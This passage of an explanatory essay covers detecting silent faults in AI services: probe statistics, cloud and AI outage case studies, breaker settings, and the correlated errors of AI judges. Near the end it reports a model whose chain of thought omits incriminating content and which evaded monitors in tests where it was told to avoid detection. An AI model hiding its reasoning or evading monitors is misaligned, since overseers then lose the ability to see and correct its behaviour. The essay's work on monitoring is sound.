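The shop from the first section could send its own test questions, or probes, to the model. If a share *p* of requests meets a fault, and each probe has the same independent chance of meeting it, then *n* probes all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the shop needs

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

The table applies this to the misrouting. The last column is based on an illustrative assumption that only one misrouted answer in ten is recognisably bad, because Anthropic has not published a figure. The times are based on a probe every five minutes, LiteLLM's default interval for active checks.

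| Share of requests misrouted | Probes to meet the fault | Probes to get a recognisably bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's service, worst hour) | 18 (1.5 hours) | 186 (15.5 hours) |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's service, from 5 August) | 373 (31 hours) | about 3,700 (13 days) |
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | 1,663 (6 days) | about 16,600 (58 days) |

A shop that probed Sonnet 4 from 5 August would very probably have received a recognisably bad answer by 18 August, more than two weeks before the fix. The same probes would take most of a day to detect a fault as large as the one on 31 August, but that peak lasted only an hour. More frequent probes would help but cost more.

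These numbers are also optimistic because they were calculated as if a single bad answer proved a fault, when a healthy model sometimes fails a test question too. If it fails 1% of the time, then under the assumptions of the last column, the 0.8% fault would raise that rate to about 1.08%. To tell the two rates apart with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the fault, the shop would need roughly 175,000 probes, or 600 days at one every five minutes. The 16% fault would raise the failure rate to about 2.6%, which the shop could establish with about 700 probes in two and a half days. Probes therefore work best with questions that a healthy model almost never gets wrong, such as whether the shop accepts returns of sale items, if the prompt includes the policy.

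Harder questions can reveal subtler losses, but only with large samples. Marginlab's tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate must reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant on 50 tasks, 4.8% on 350 and 2.3% on 1,400. The word limit of April 2026 was in force for four days, during which the tracker would have run 200 tasks, enough to detect a change of 6% or 7%. A drop of 3% would probably have looked like noise, even though the tracker runs the real product.

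Sticky routing, which sends every follow-up in a conversation to the same server as the first message, also undermines the formula. If the shop sends all 373 probes in one conversation, they all test the same server, so the chance of meeting the 0.8% fault is 0.8%, not 95%. Spreading the probes over ten conversations raises it to only about 8%. Each probe therefore needs a new conversation, and possibly a new connection or account, depending on how the router recognises follow-ups.

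Probes that only start fresh conversations would never have found the bug of March 2026, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. To catch it, a probe has to open a session, wait, return and ask about something that depends on the earlier reasoning. Each session allows perhaps twenty of these checks a day, so the operator has to run many sessions at once. A sensible set of probes would include both fresh and resumed sessions, in roughly the proportions in which customers use them.

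### The same path, but a separate judge

In each of these cases, a check would encounter the fault only if it used the service much as users did. In 2025 it had to use Anthropic's own API, because the second and third faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI and the first was much rarer there. In 2026 it had to use the public build of Claude Code, with its real settings and prompt.

But a check that shares everything with the service can fail with it. Suppose the shop's test program sends its question through the chat window, asks the same model whether the reply is right, and reports the result through the chat system's own log. A misconfigured server could then make both the answer and the model's assessment of it wrong, and a failure of the chat system could delay the alarm. Using an AI model as the judge creates other problems, even when it is a different model.

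The shop can reduce this conflict by separating the steps of a check. The test question should enter where a customer's question does and pass through the same prompt, gateway and load balancer. A separate machine should then compare the reply with a stored answer and send any alarm by a route outside the chat system. In the formula from the first section, following the users' path reduces *m*, the share of ordinary failures that the check misses. Keeping the comparison and the alarm separate from the chat system reduces *b*, the share of failures that also disable the check.

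Anthropic's remedies mostly extend what its checks cover. After the 2025 faults, it said it would continuously run quality evaluations on its production systems, and it added checks for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A rule that flags Thai script in a reply to an English question needs no AI judge and would have caught some of the second fault's output. After the 2026 case, Anthropic said it would have more staff use the exact public build, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and introduce risky changes gradually.

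Customers have another reason to keep a judge of their own. In the 2026 postmortem Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Yet Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June of that year the company placed hidden restrictions on Claude that could alter its answers to some questions about language-model research. The aim was to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models. Anthropic withdrew the restrictions after two days, on 10 June, and conceded that it had been wrong not to tell users. It said it would in future notify them when it blocks or diverts a request. The episode is consistent with Anthropic's narrower assurance of 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But it means that a provider may change a model's answers on purpose without announcing it,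 and a customer who relies on the provider's status page would not find out.

### What should trip the breaker

A known-answer probe gives the clearest signal for tripping the breaker automatically, though its coverage is narrow. The rule is easy to state (for example, three wrong answers about sale items within an hour), and an engineer can check afterwards whether the breaker acted correctly.

Comparing a service's answers with those from a trusted reference can detect a wider range of faults. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the basic method, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a version that, for each prompt, ranks one answer from the service among several from a trusted copy of the model. If both run the same model, the ranks should spread evenly. The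 test is less likely to detect a substitution when a smaller share of answers comes from the altered model, so misrouting of 0.8% would also be hard to detect this way.

Anthropic's engineers made this kind of comparison when they tracked down the third fault. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's chips. A customer cannot do this, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The nearest substitute is to compare the service's current output with its past output. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a test that compares text samples from different dates. It can also detect when the proportions in a mixture of two models change, which is roughly what happened to Sonnet 4 on 29 August. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that uses the token probabilities some APIs report and can detect a change as small as a single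 step of additional training. In August 2025 a customer could also have compared Anthropic's API with Claude on Bedrock, which had far fewer faulty answers.

These comparisons detect different answers, which are not necessarily worse ones. Providers change their hardware and software for good reasons. When Anthropic replaced the faulty approximate method with an exact one, it warned that the correct version might treat some borderline tokens slightly differently, so a sensitive comparison could have raised an alarm over the repair. *KBF* (2026), a paper on a related auditing method, points out that a failed test indicates inconsistency with the reference under the tested conditions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of AI models, cautions that a passed test does not certify faithful service, because it covers only the samples tested. Comparisons are therefore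 more useful for helping engineers decide where to look than for deciding when to cut off a model.

User complaints have the best coverage of the three, because people outside the system ask real questions over the real path and judge the answers. They were decisive in both of Anthropic's cases. But they are slow, and Willison observes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* recalls that in 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied changing its models significantly after release.

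Even careful evidence can mislead. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing first. InfoQ judges that her symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to a detailed user analysis that one of the changes it discussed only hid the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it.

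Complaints also require somebody to read the answers. A user quoted by InfoQ said that a person at the keyboard can see a drop in quality and correct for it, but in an automated pipeline the drop goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". If users can complain only through a button inside the product, a fault in the product may disable that button. Some Claude Code users sent reports with its /feedback command, while others posted reproducible examples online, where a fault in the tool could not block them.

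False alarms are a problem for every signal because real faults are rare. Suppose a serious silent fault occurs in one week out of 100, and a check raises an alarm in 90% of bad weeks and 5% of good ones. In 10,000 weeks there would be 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so if the breaker tripped on every alarm, about five trips in six would be mistakes. If it tripped only when a second, equally accurate signal also raised an alarm, and the two signals' errors were independent, there would be 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones. The breaker would miss 19 bad weeks instead of 10, but roughly three trips in four would be justified. Probes and complaints suit this arrangement because a rumour that the model has got worse could increase complaints but would not change the model's answers to test questions.

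Even a justified trip may not help, depending on the size of the fault and the quality of the fallback. While 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, moving every customer to a model that gives bad answers one percentage point more often would have done more harm than the fault. At 16%, the same move would have been worthwhile if most of the misrouted requests got bad answers.

Whether switching hosts helps also depends on the cause of the fault. In 2025 the shop could have avoided most of the trouble by switching to the same Claude model on Bedrock, but a second host offers no protection when the model itself has learned something false. In 2026 switching hosts would probably not have helped anyone who kept the same version of Claude Code. In 2025 Anthropic, unlike its customers, could also stop sending ordinary requests to the misconfigured servers and leave the rest running. The shop reaches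 them all through one address, so its breaker has to cut off every server or none.

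## When the monitoring itself fails

A judge and an alarm that run outside the shop's chat system still need servers, a network and a way to find each other's addresses, and so do the engineers who respond to the alarm. In December 2024 OpenAI's engineers knew within minutes what was wrong with their service but could not reach the controls to fix it. In October 2025 Amazon's health checks took working servers out of service.

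### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers that a program called Kubernetes manages. Each cluster has a data plane, which runs the models and answers users, and a control plane, which starts, stops and moves the programs that do this work. David Mauskop, an engineer at the hosting company Render, explains in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (2024) that if the control plane fails, programs already running should continue, but nobody can install or remove anything.

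OpenAI installed a new telemetry service (software that collects measurements) across its clusters to monitor their control planes more closely. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service made every server send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the cluster's size, so a cluster of 2,000 servers would produce about 400 times the load of a cluster of 100. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found no problem. It had also checked processor and memory use in all its clusters, but not the load on the control plane.

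The rollout reached the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 pm Pacific time. Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a system for looking up network addresses, and OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Little seemed wrong at first, because each server kept a temporary copy of the addresses it had looked up, and these copies took up to 20 minutes to expire.

Engineers received alerts at 3:13 and had identified the cause by 3:16, when the first customers noticed a problem. But the rollout continued for another four minutes. Disruption peaked at 3:40, which is consistent with the stored addresses expiring after 20 minutes.

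Engineers had to remove the telemetry service through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept the command. They shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new resource-heavy requests, and added servers to the control plane, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause. ChatGPT fully recovered at 7:01, and the last models in the API at 7:38.

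Mauskop disputes one detail, writing that a DNS server needs the control plane only when it is restarting. Render found this out in 2022, when it rebooted control-plane machines that also ran its DNS servers. Mauskop suggests that OpenAI's DNS servers may have restarted too, either from the overload or because engineers were adding control-plane servers, though this is an outsider's guess. If adding servers caused the restart, one of the remedies would have made the outage worse. Render later moved its DNS servers to the data plane, and its customers' programs kept running when a telemetry service overloaded several of its control planes in May 2024.

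### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the second outage to the program that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of this program ran independently in separate zones (groups of data centres), but all three updated the same addresses.

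Late on 19 October, one copy of the program fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. It had checked only once, before it started, that its set was newer than the last. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address at all. The program could not repair this, so engineers had to restore the addresses themselves, which they did at 2:25 am Pacific time on 20 October.

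The failure also disrupted the systems that start new servers. By 5:28 am AWS could start servers again, but a backlog delayed their network settings, so some started without a working connection.

A separate subsystem runs the health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads traffic over a customer's servers. That subsystem brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer's own machines and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failing and passing, and each change took capacity out of service or put it back. This extra work slowed the subsystem, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that moved traffic away from entire zones. Customers' connections failed where the remaining zones could not carry the load.

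AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 engineers disabled automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back and ended the extra connection errors. This was a forced run, and the engineers were right to order it. They turned failover back on at 2:09 pm, shortly after AWS could start servers normally again. If a zone had really failed during those four and a half hours, a person would have had to notice and move the traffic.

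The failed checks also caused automatic systems to shut down servers belonging to Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. This damage took longer to undo because AWS was still having trouble starting replacements, and Lambda did not have enough capacity again until 11:27. A breaker can reverse a mistaken diversion of traffic in seconds, but if it has destroyed a healthy server, recovery depends on the supply of new ones.

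### Separating the check, the infrastructure and the override

A check should be independent of the component it judges. The shop's grader was not independent, because it read the same outdated returns policy as the support model. AWS's checks were independent, at least in design, because a separate subsystem ran them.

The check should also not share a network or servers with the component it monitors, as AWS's checks did. The formula in the first section counts only the failures that a check misses, but at AWS the shared fault made the check report failures that did not exist. During Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, Google posted its first report about an hour late because its status page was down too, and some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud received no signal, according to a copy of Google's account published by Ventrata, a customer.

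The override should be independent of both the component and the check. OpenAI's engineers were alerted promptly and diagnosed the problem correctly, but they needed the failed control plane to fix it. At AWS, engineers could still turn off the failover, although earlier that night they had to repair internal tools before the recovery could proceed. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) compares OpenAI's case with Facebook's 2021 outage, when the network failure kept engineers from reaching the data centres in the usual way and the loss of DNS broke many of their tools.

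The shop could have the same weakness without knowing it. Its "stop the model" button may be on a settings page that runs on the same cloud as the chat, behind a login that uses the same DNS. An engineer can check this by blocking the chat system's network in a test and then trying the button.

### Break-glass access in practice

After the December outage, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee access to an overloaded control plane. It promised emergency break-glass access that would let engineers reach the control plane "in any circumstances". It also said it would make the data plane less dependent on the control plane and test whether the data plane could keep running without it.

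Six months later, on the night of 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network. Errors in ChatGPT peaked at about 35%, and full recovery took until 3 pm the next day. OpenAI said recovery took longer because it lacked break-glass (emergency) tools for restoring the servers' connections. It had promised different tools in December, so the outage does not prove that it broke its promise, but emergency access to one set of controls may not help with another.

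Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during these outages. In the November outage, customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's dashboard could not change their settings, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also gone down.

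Cloudflare already had break-glass routes, but only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. In May 2026 Cloudflare said it had built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services. It rehearsed them on 7 April with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare gives no times or failure counts from the drill, so it is hard to judge how well the routes worked. Wider access also adds risk for a security company, because an attacker could try each extra emergency route.

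Access to the controls is of little use to engineers if an automatic system then reverses their decision. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI's engineers withdrew a faulty configuration that had disrupted logins. They tried to block its return, but the block failed because of a bug, and an automated deployment reinstalled it. The second disruption began about an hour and a half after the first had ended (OpenAI, 2026).

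The controls may also belong to someone else. Two days earlier, while OpenAI was recovering from a network failure at an infrastructure provider, the provider's automatic defence against traffic floods began dropping OpenAI's traffic. OpenAI had to ask the provider to lift the restriction (OpenAI, 2026).

### Limits on automatic removal

AWS promised to add a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover. It did not say what the limit would be.

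A suitable limit depends on how busy the servers are. If servers run at a share *u* of their capacity and the breaker removes a share *r* of them, the load on each remaining server becomes

**u / (1 − r)**

If the servers run at a fraction *u* of their capacity and the breaker removes a fraction *r* of them, the remaining servers are overloaded once *r* exceeds 1 − *u*. At 70% load, the breaker can remove up to 30% of the servers. Beyond that, healthy servers begin to time out, fail their health checks and are removed too, which increases the load on the rest.

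Limiting how fast servers can be removed gives people time to act. If a fleet of 100 servers at 70% load lost one server a minute, the limit Haken suggests, the remaining servers would be overloaded after 30 minutes. AWS's engineers took 164 minutes to disable failover after detecting the false alarms, so in a similar case the shop would also want a cap on the total number of servers removed.

But when the alarms are correct, a cap keeps some faulty servers in use. Suppose 50 of the 100 servers are broken and the cap allows only 30 to be removed. The 70 servers left in service include 20 broken ones, so about 29% of requests fail. Without the cap, the 50 good servers would have to handle the work of 70 and turn away at least 29% of requests. If the broken servers return plain errors, the cap therefore does customers almost no extra harm, and it helps a great deal when the alarms are false.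 If the broken servers give wrong refund advice, the comparison changes, because with the cap about 29% of requests get wrong answers instead of being refused.

The number of changes applied at once when a circuit breaker is released also needs a limit. On 4 March 2026, a circuit breaker at OpenAI had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automatic systems kept adding changes to the queue based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service. Errors rose for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned capacity by hand. OpenAI (2026) promised to prevent such large batches after a long pause and to make the state of its circuit breakers easier to see. Discarding the queue and recalculating the changes would also deal with the outdated information.

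### Failing open and failing closed

Some load balancers ignore health checks altogether when too many servers fail them. Envoy, a program that directs traffic between services, does this by default when fewer than half of the servers are available. Under Envoy's *Panic threshold*, the operator can choose whether traffic then goes to all servers (failing open) or to none (failing closed). If a backup group has enough healthy servers, Envoy shifts traffic there before it starts ignoring the health checks. For example, when 25% of the main group and all of the backup group are healthy, it sends 65% of the traffic to the backup and still follows the health checks.

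By default, AWS's Network Load Balancer fails open only when every server in every zone has failed its check. That may explain why the rule did not help customers in October 2025, when false alarms removed only part of their capacity. AWS's *Update the target group health settings for your Network Load Balancer* describes how operators can set an earlier threshold.

The argument for failing open is that a hundred ordinary servers seldom break at the same moment, so when all of them fail a check, the check or the network is a likely cause. This reasoning is much weaker for an AI component, because a hundred servers that run the same model with the same prompt can all start giving the same wrong answer after one update. A correct check will then fail all of them.

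Envoy's default could also make such a fault suddenly worse. Suppose a faulty update spreads gradually through the shop's 100 model servers, with no backup group, and a deep check correctly fails each server that receives it. While 50 servers pass, customers get answers only from those 50. When one more fails, Envoy sends traffic to all 100, and about 51% of requests reach a server with the faulty update. The share could be higher if the balancer prefers the server with the fewest requests in progress. Cui, summarising an article by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek, notes that under this policy a broken server that fails quickly can attract more traffic than healthy ones. A model that gives short wrong answers could also attract more traffic.

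The choice can be put as a simple calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a mass alarm is false, *V* the value of a good answer compared with a refusal, and *H* the harm of a bad answer compared with a refusal. If a true alarm means that all the answers are bad, failing open is better on average when

**q > H / (V + H)**

For a web page that either loads or returns an error, *H* is close to zero, so failing open is nearly always right. If wrong refund advice does nine times as much harm as a good answer does good, the shop should fail open only if it is more than 90% sure that the alarm is false. The threshold would be higher for advice on drug doses.

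Shallow and deep health checks therefore need different settings. If the shop's servers fail a shallow check, the shop can safely try them anyway, because a server that does not respond cannot give anyone a wrong answer. If they fail a deep check, the shop should use its fallback or refuse to answer until a person has looked at some of the replies. A menu of fixed replies in the backup group would keep Envoy from ignoring the checks, as long as the menu stayed healthy and could handle the traffic.

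A safeguard can also fail open, which lets traffic through unchecked. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 began when its network could not read an update for a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare has since changed the system to keep using the last configuration that worked, which it calls failing stale, and to let traffic through if there is none. Some bots may get in, but that does much less harm than closing the websites to everyone. If a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions were set to fail open, those instructions would get through whenever the filter crashed.

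Even a well-chosen setting works only if the system recognises the failure. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's Support Center moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem that supplied account information began returning invalid responses. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass the subsystem if requests to it failed, but had not planned for requests that succeeded and returned wrong information. The Support Center therefore accepted the invalid responses and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

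## Using one AI model to check another

Amazon's Support Center accepted invalid account data because the requests for it had succeeded. A second AI model can check the content of a response, even when there is no stored answer to compare it with. If a customer asks a shop whether she can return a dress that a tailor has altered, the second model can read her question, the reply and the returns policy, and decide whether the reply follows from the policy. Researchers call a model in this role an AI judge. It is attractive as a health check because nobody has to predict the question.

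### From a score to a trip

Suppose the judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Ordinary code flags every answer that scores below 0.5 and calculates the share of the last 200 graded answers that were flagged. The breaker trips when that share reaches 10%.

If *s* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and *a* the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, then

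**share flagged = c × s + a × (1 − s)**

Suppose a judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones. When 1% of the model's answers are wrong, the judge flags 3.9% of all answers, or about 8 in 200. More than three quarters of those flags are mistakes, so a single flag should not trip the breaker. If an update makes 20% of the answers wrong, the judge flags 20.4%, or about 41 in 200, and the breaker trips.

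The judge can grade answers after customers have received them, which protects only later customers. Grading each answer before sending it would protect everyone, but every customer would wait for two models instead of one.

The 90% is the uncertain part, because it depends on how often the judge makes the same mistakes as the support model.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used existing results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the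 Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, also showed correlated errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

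They also simulated a judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Errors in the test may exaggerate these results. The Helm questions come from the MMLU benchmark, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions to an earlier re-check, which had flagged 6.25% of them as faulty. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right one appear to share a mistake. Faulty questions could account for up to 31% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 80%, and up to 62% for a model that scores 90%. This could partly explain why accurate models seem to have more errors in common.

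Accuracy also complicates the measurement in another way. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will usually agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a similarity measure, CAPA, that subtracts this chance agreement:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

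On questions with four options, two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 81.3% of questions. If two models with that accuracy chose the same option on 91% of questions, their CAPA would be about 0.52, where zero means no more agreement than chance and one means complete agreement. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so an answer given a probability only slightly higher than the others counts differently from one given a probability near 100%.

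Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. The study doesn't establish causation, and it measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

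Most of those models are now old, but 2026 studies have found the same pattern in newer ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap arises because some questions are hard for all frontier models. Adjusting for that reduced the average correlation between frontier judges' errors from 0.47 to 0.28.

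Hossain and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues about how much the provider matters. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same company. The second figure comes from just three Gemini models, so it is weak evidence that the provider never matters. Even in Kim and colleagues' study, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

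The evidence against letting a model check itself is stronger. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking by a model from another family improved results more than self-checking or checking within a family. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model adds little. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, hid from each model whose answers it was checking. Every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

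### More judges

If one judge shares the model's mistakes, the shop might try nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

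**effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2**

The total would never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar judges the shop added. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, because people often differed on these sentences.

Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct minority was often outvoted.

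A shop could instead flag an answer when any judge objects. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another model found 56.7%. The combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song's records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output. Flagging an answer on a single objection would also pass on every judge's false alarms.

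### How much protection a second model adds

The 64% figure from Hossain and colleagues allows a rough estimate for the shop. The estimate assumes that the support model and the judge are both frontier models, that the judge approves a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, and that a figure measured on pairs of responses also holds for customers' questions. Of 10,000 wrong answers in a million requests, the judge would miss 6,400. If the judge's errors were independent of the support model's, it would miss only 830, based on its overall error rate of 8.3%.

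The second model therefore catches about a third of the errors instead of over nine tenths. In the formula from the first section, *b* would be about 0.6, three times the illustrative value used there.

This may be too pessimistic. If 2% of the test's labels were wrong, and all the judges were right on those pairs, the 64% would fall to about 53%. A judge that can read the current returns policy should also do better than one that relies on its training, unless its copy comes from the same outdated file the support model uses.

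A judge that lets 64% of wrong answers through is a poor filter, but a breaker only has to detect that wrong answers have become more common. The same figures imply that the judge flags about 3.3% of correct answers. If the share of wrong answers rises from 1% to 20%, the share flagged rises from 3.6% to 9.8%, just below the shop's 10% limit, so the breaker might trip late or not at all. With a limit of 7% over 500 graded answers, the breaker would trip at 35 flags. The shop would expect 18 flags normally and 49 after the fault, so the breaker would catch the fault about 98% of the time and very rarely trip by mistake.

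This assumes that shared mistakes are scattered evenly among the wrong answers. Often a single cause, such as a misreading of the rule on sale items, produces the same wrong answer hundreds of times. If the judge makes the same mistake, it will approve all of them, and a larger sample will not help. If it applies the rule correctly, it may flag nearly all. The average of 64% covers both situations, and the shop cannot know beforehand which one it will face.

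The shop could look for a judge whose errors overlap less, but the frontier judge is better for detecting a rise in wrong answers because it is more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run), but the small judges were right only 66% of the time. Their published figures imply that a small judge would object to about 57% of a frontier model's errors and about 33% of its correct answers. If wrong answers rose from 1% to 20%, the share it flagged would rise only from 33% to 38%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the fault, the shop would need about 1,200 graded answers to detect the change, compared with about 165 for the frontier judge.

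Even the 57% may overstate how well the small judge performs. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, compared three models as checkers and reports that the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

### Relying on the model's own account

The shop could spend less by asking the support model to state its confidence in each answer and counting the answers below 70%. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), these confidence scores should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and should discriminate, so that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that reports 80% for every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong answers.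 Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models and named predictability, which covers both properties, as one of the two areas most in need of research.

A model's confidence is least useful for detecting the faults that most need a deep check. If a support model is given an outdated policy and nothing in its input indicates that the policy is outdated, its average confidence may stay the same while its answers become wrong.

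Some APIs report the probability of each token, another measure of the model's uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared this measure with the uncertainty of a second model reading the same answer. In one set of tests with models of similar size, the second model's uncertainty predicted errors better when the first model was right only 39% of the time, but the first model's own uncertainty predicted them better when that model was right 59% or 66% of the time. A second model therefore does not always detect errors better than the first model's own signals, at least when the fault leaves those signals intact.

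Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge that reads it may detect that the model ignored the policy or guessed an order number, even if the final answer looks fine. But the reasoning is useful only if the judge can understand it and it reflects what the model is actually doing. Since the model being checked produces the reasoning, a fault in the model can make the reasoning unreliable too.

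The chain of thought may also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's more detailed safety document as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In some tests Astra's behaviour escaped OpenAI's monitors, though OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. Its other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still monitors Astra's sessions, but it concluded that auditors also need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

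According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts were more worried that other companies would follow OpenAI and go further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

Alarming reasoning is good grounds for tripping the breaker, but harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the model works and should not be enough to reset the breaker. If a new version writes less in its chain of thought, it may be flagged less often even though its behaviour has not improved. Where the model takes actions, the shop can avoid this problem by checking them directly, since a refund, for example, appears in the payment records whatever the model wrote about it.

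### Rules, judges and people

Fixed rules cost little to run and are free of a language model's misconceptions, but they miss faults that nobody wrote a rule for. A rule that detects Thai script in English replies would not have caught the Claude Code bug of March 2026, which made the model forgetful. An AI judge that read whole sessions might have noticed Claude repeating itself, even if nobody had told it to look for that fault.

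Staff can also recognise new faults, and they need to read few answers to find a large one. If a fault raises the error rate from 1% to 20%, a person who recognises every wrong answer needs to read only 22 answers. Treating two or more wrong answers as a sign of a fault would catch it about 95% of the time and give a false alarm about 2% of the time. If each answer takes three minutes to read, the sample takes a little over an hour. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take about 500 answers, or 25 hours.

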